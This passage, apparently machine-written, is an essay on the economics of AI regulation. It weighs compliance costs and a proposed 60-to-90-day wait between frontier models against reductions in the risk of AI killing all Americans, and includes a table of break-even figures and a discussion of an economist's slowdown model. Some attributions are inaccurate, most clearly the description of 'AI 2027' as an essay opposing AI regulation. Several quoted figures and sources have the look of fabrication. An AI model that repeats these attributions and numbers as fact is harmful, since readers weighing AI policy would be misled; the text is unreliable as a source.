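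Compliance costs are easier to estimate. *AI 2027*, an essay opposing AI regulation, cites an estimate that a US reporting rule could take up to 1,140 hours per business. At $100 an hour, that would cost 100 businesses about $11 million. If all American lives are valued at $3.3 quadrillion, the rule would break even by lowering the chance of AI killing all Americans by about 3 in a billion. The rule looks wasteful if a report lists only the hours, but it can look worthwhile if the report multiplies a guessed reduction in risk by $3.3 quadrillion.

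### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes outside testing and government power to block risky training, but the wait is the easiest part to analyse.

The main cost is the delay to later models and any benefits they bring. The table assumes that a 90-day wait delays every later benefit by a quarter of a year. For growth, it counts the output lost over ten years, without discounting, based on today's US GDP of about $28 trillion.

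| What the wait delays | Cost to Americans | Cut in the risk of killing all Americans needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One extra percentage point of growth a year | $700 billion | 0.02 percentage points |
| Eight extra points, as in Jones's model | $5.6 trillion | 0.17 percentage points |
| A halving of death rates, as in Jones's model | about 400,000 lives | 0.125 percentage points |

The last row doesn't require a value of a statistical life (VSL), because it compares lives with lives. If AI would bring both faster growth and longer lives, the losses from delaying each add up, and a company that waited before each of four new models would delay the benefits by a year. But the actual loss could be much smaller, because customers might use the new model during the wait and engineers could keep working with the old one.

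A slowdown in AI should also be compared with the progress that would have happened without it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a signatory of a July 2026 open letter on pacing AI, who envisions a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. On that view, people would give up some future acceleration but nothing they already have.

Another possible cost of waiting is that the leading country loses its lead. According to the AI Futures Project, that country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. One three-month wait would use up a quarter of that year, and four in a row would use up all of it unless the rival waited too. Whether losing the lead adds to the danger depends on how careful the rival is, and there is no figure for that.

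The benefits are that testers would have time to find faults and researchers could study the new model before it shapes its successor. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled larger slowdowns, assuming the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% risk at full speed. In one policy, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule from a later start. In the model, this lowers the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

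Gan does not convert risk and services into the same unit. If the services are worth $1 trillion a year, customers lose about $650 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all Americans, cutting the risk from 75% to 8% is worth more than $2 quadrillion. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the policy would still break even at an original risk of about 1 in 5,000.

The productivity of safety research is the doubtful part of this estimate, because nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk. In Gan's main scenario, a month of research with all of a company's computing power cuts the danger by about a fifth. The company could then meet a strict monthly limit on risk with a policy under which customers lose 4.1% of the value of their services. The loss rises to 13% if research is about 70% as productive as in the main scenario. If it is less than 57% as productive,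 no policy can meet the limit without delaying development by more than a year.

The case for a wait of 60 to 90 days depends on the same missing number. If a company learns nothing useful in that time, it has only delayed both the danger and the benefits. Companies that tried the wait could record how many serious faults they found during it and how often they changed or withheld a model as a result. Those counts would not measure the chance of extinction, but if several waits in a row changed nothing, officials would have reason to doubt that the next one was worth $700 billion.
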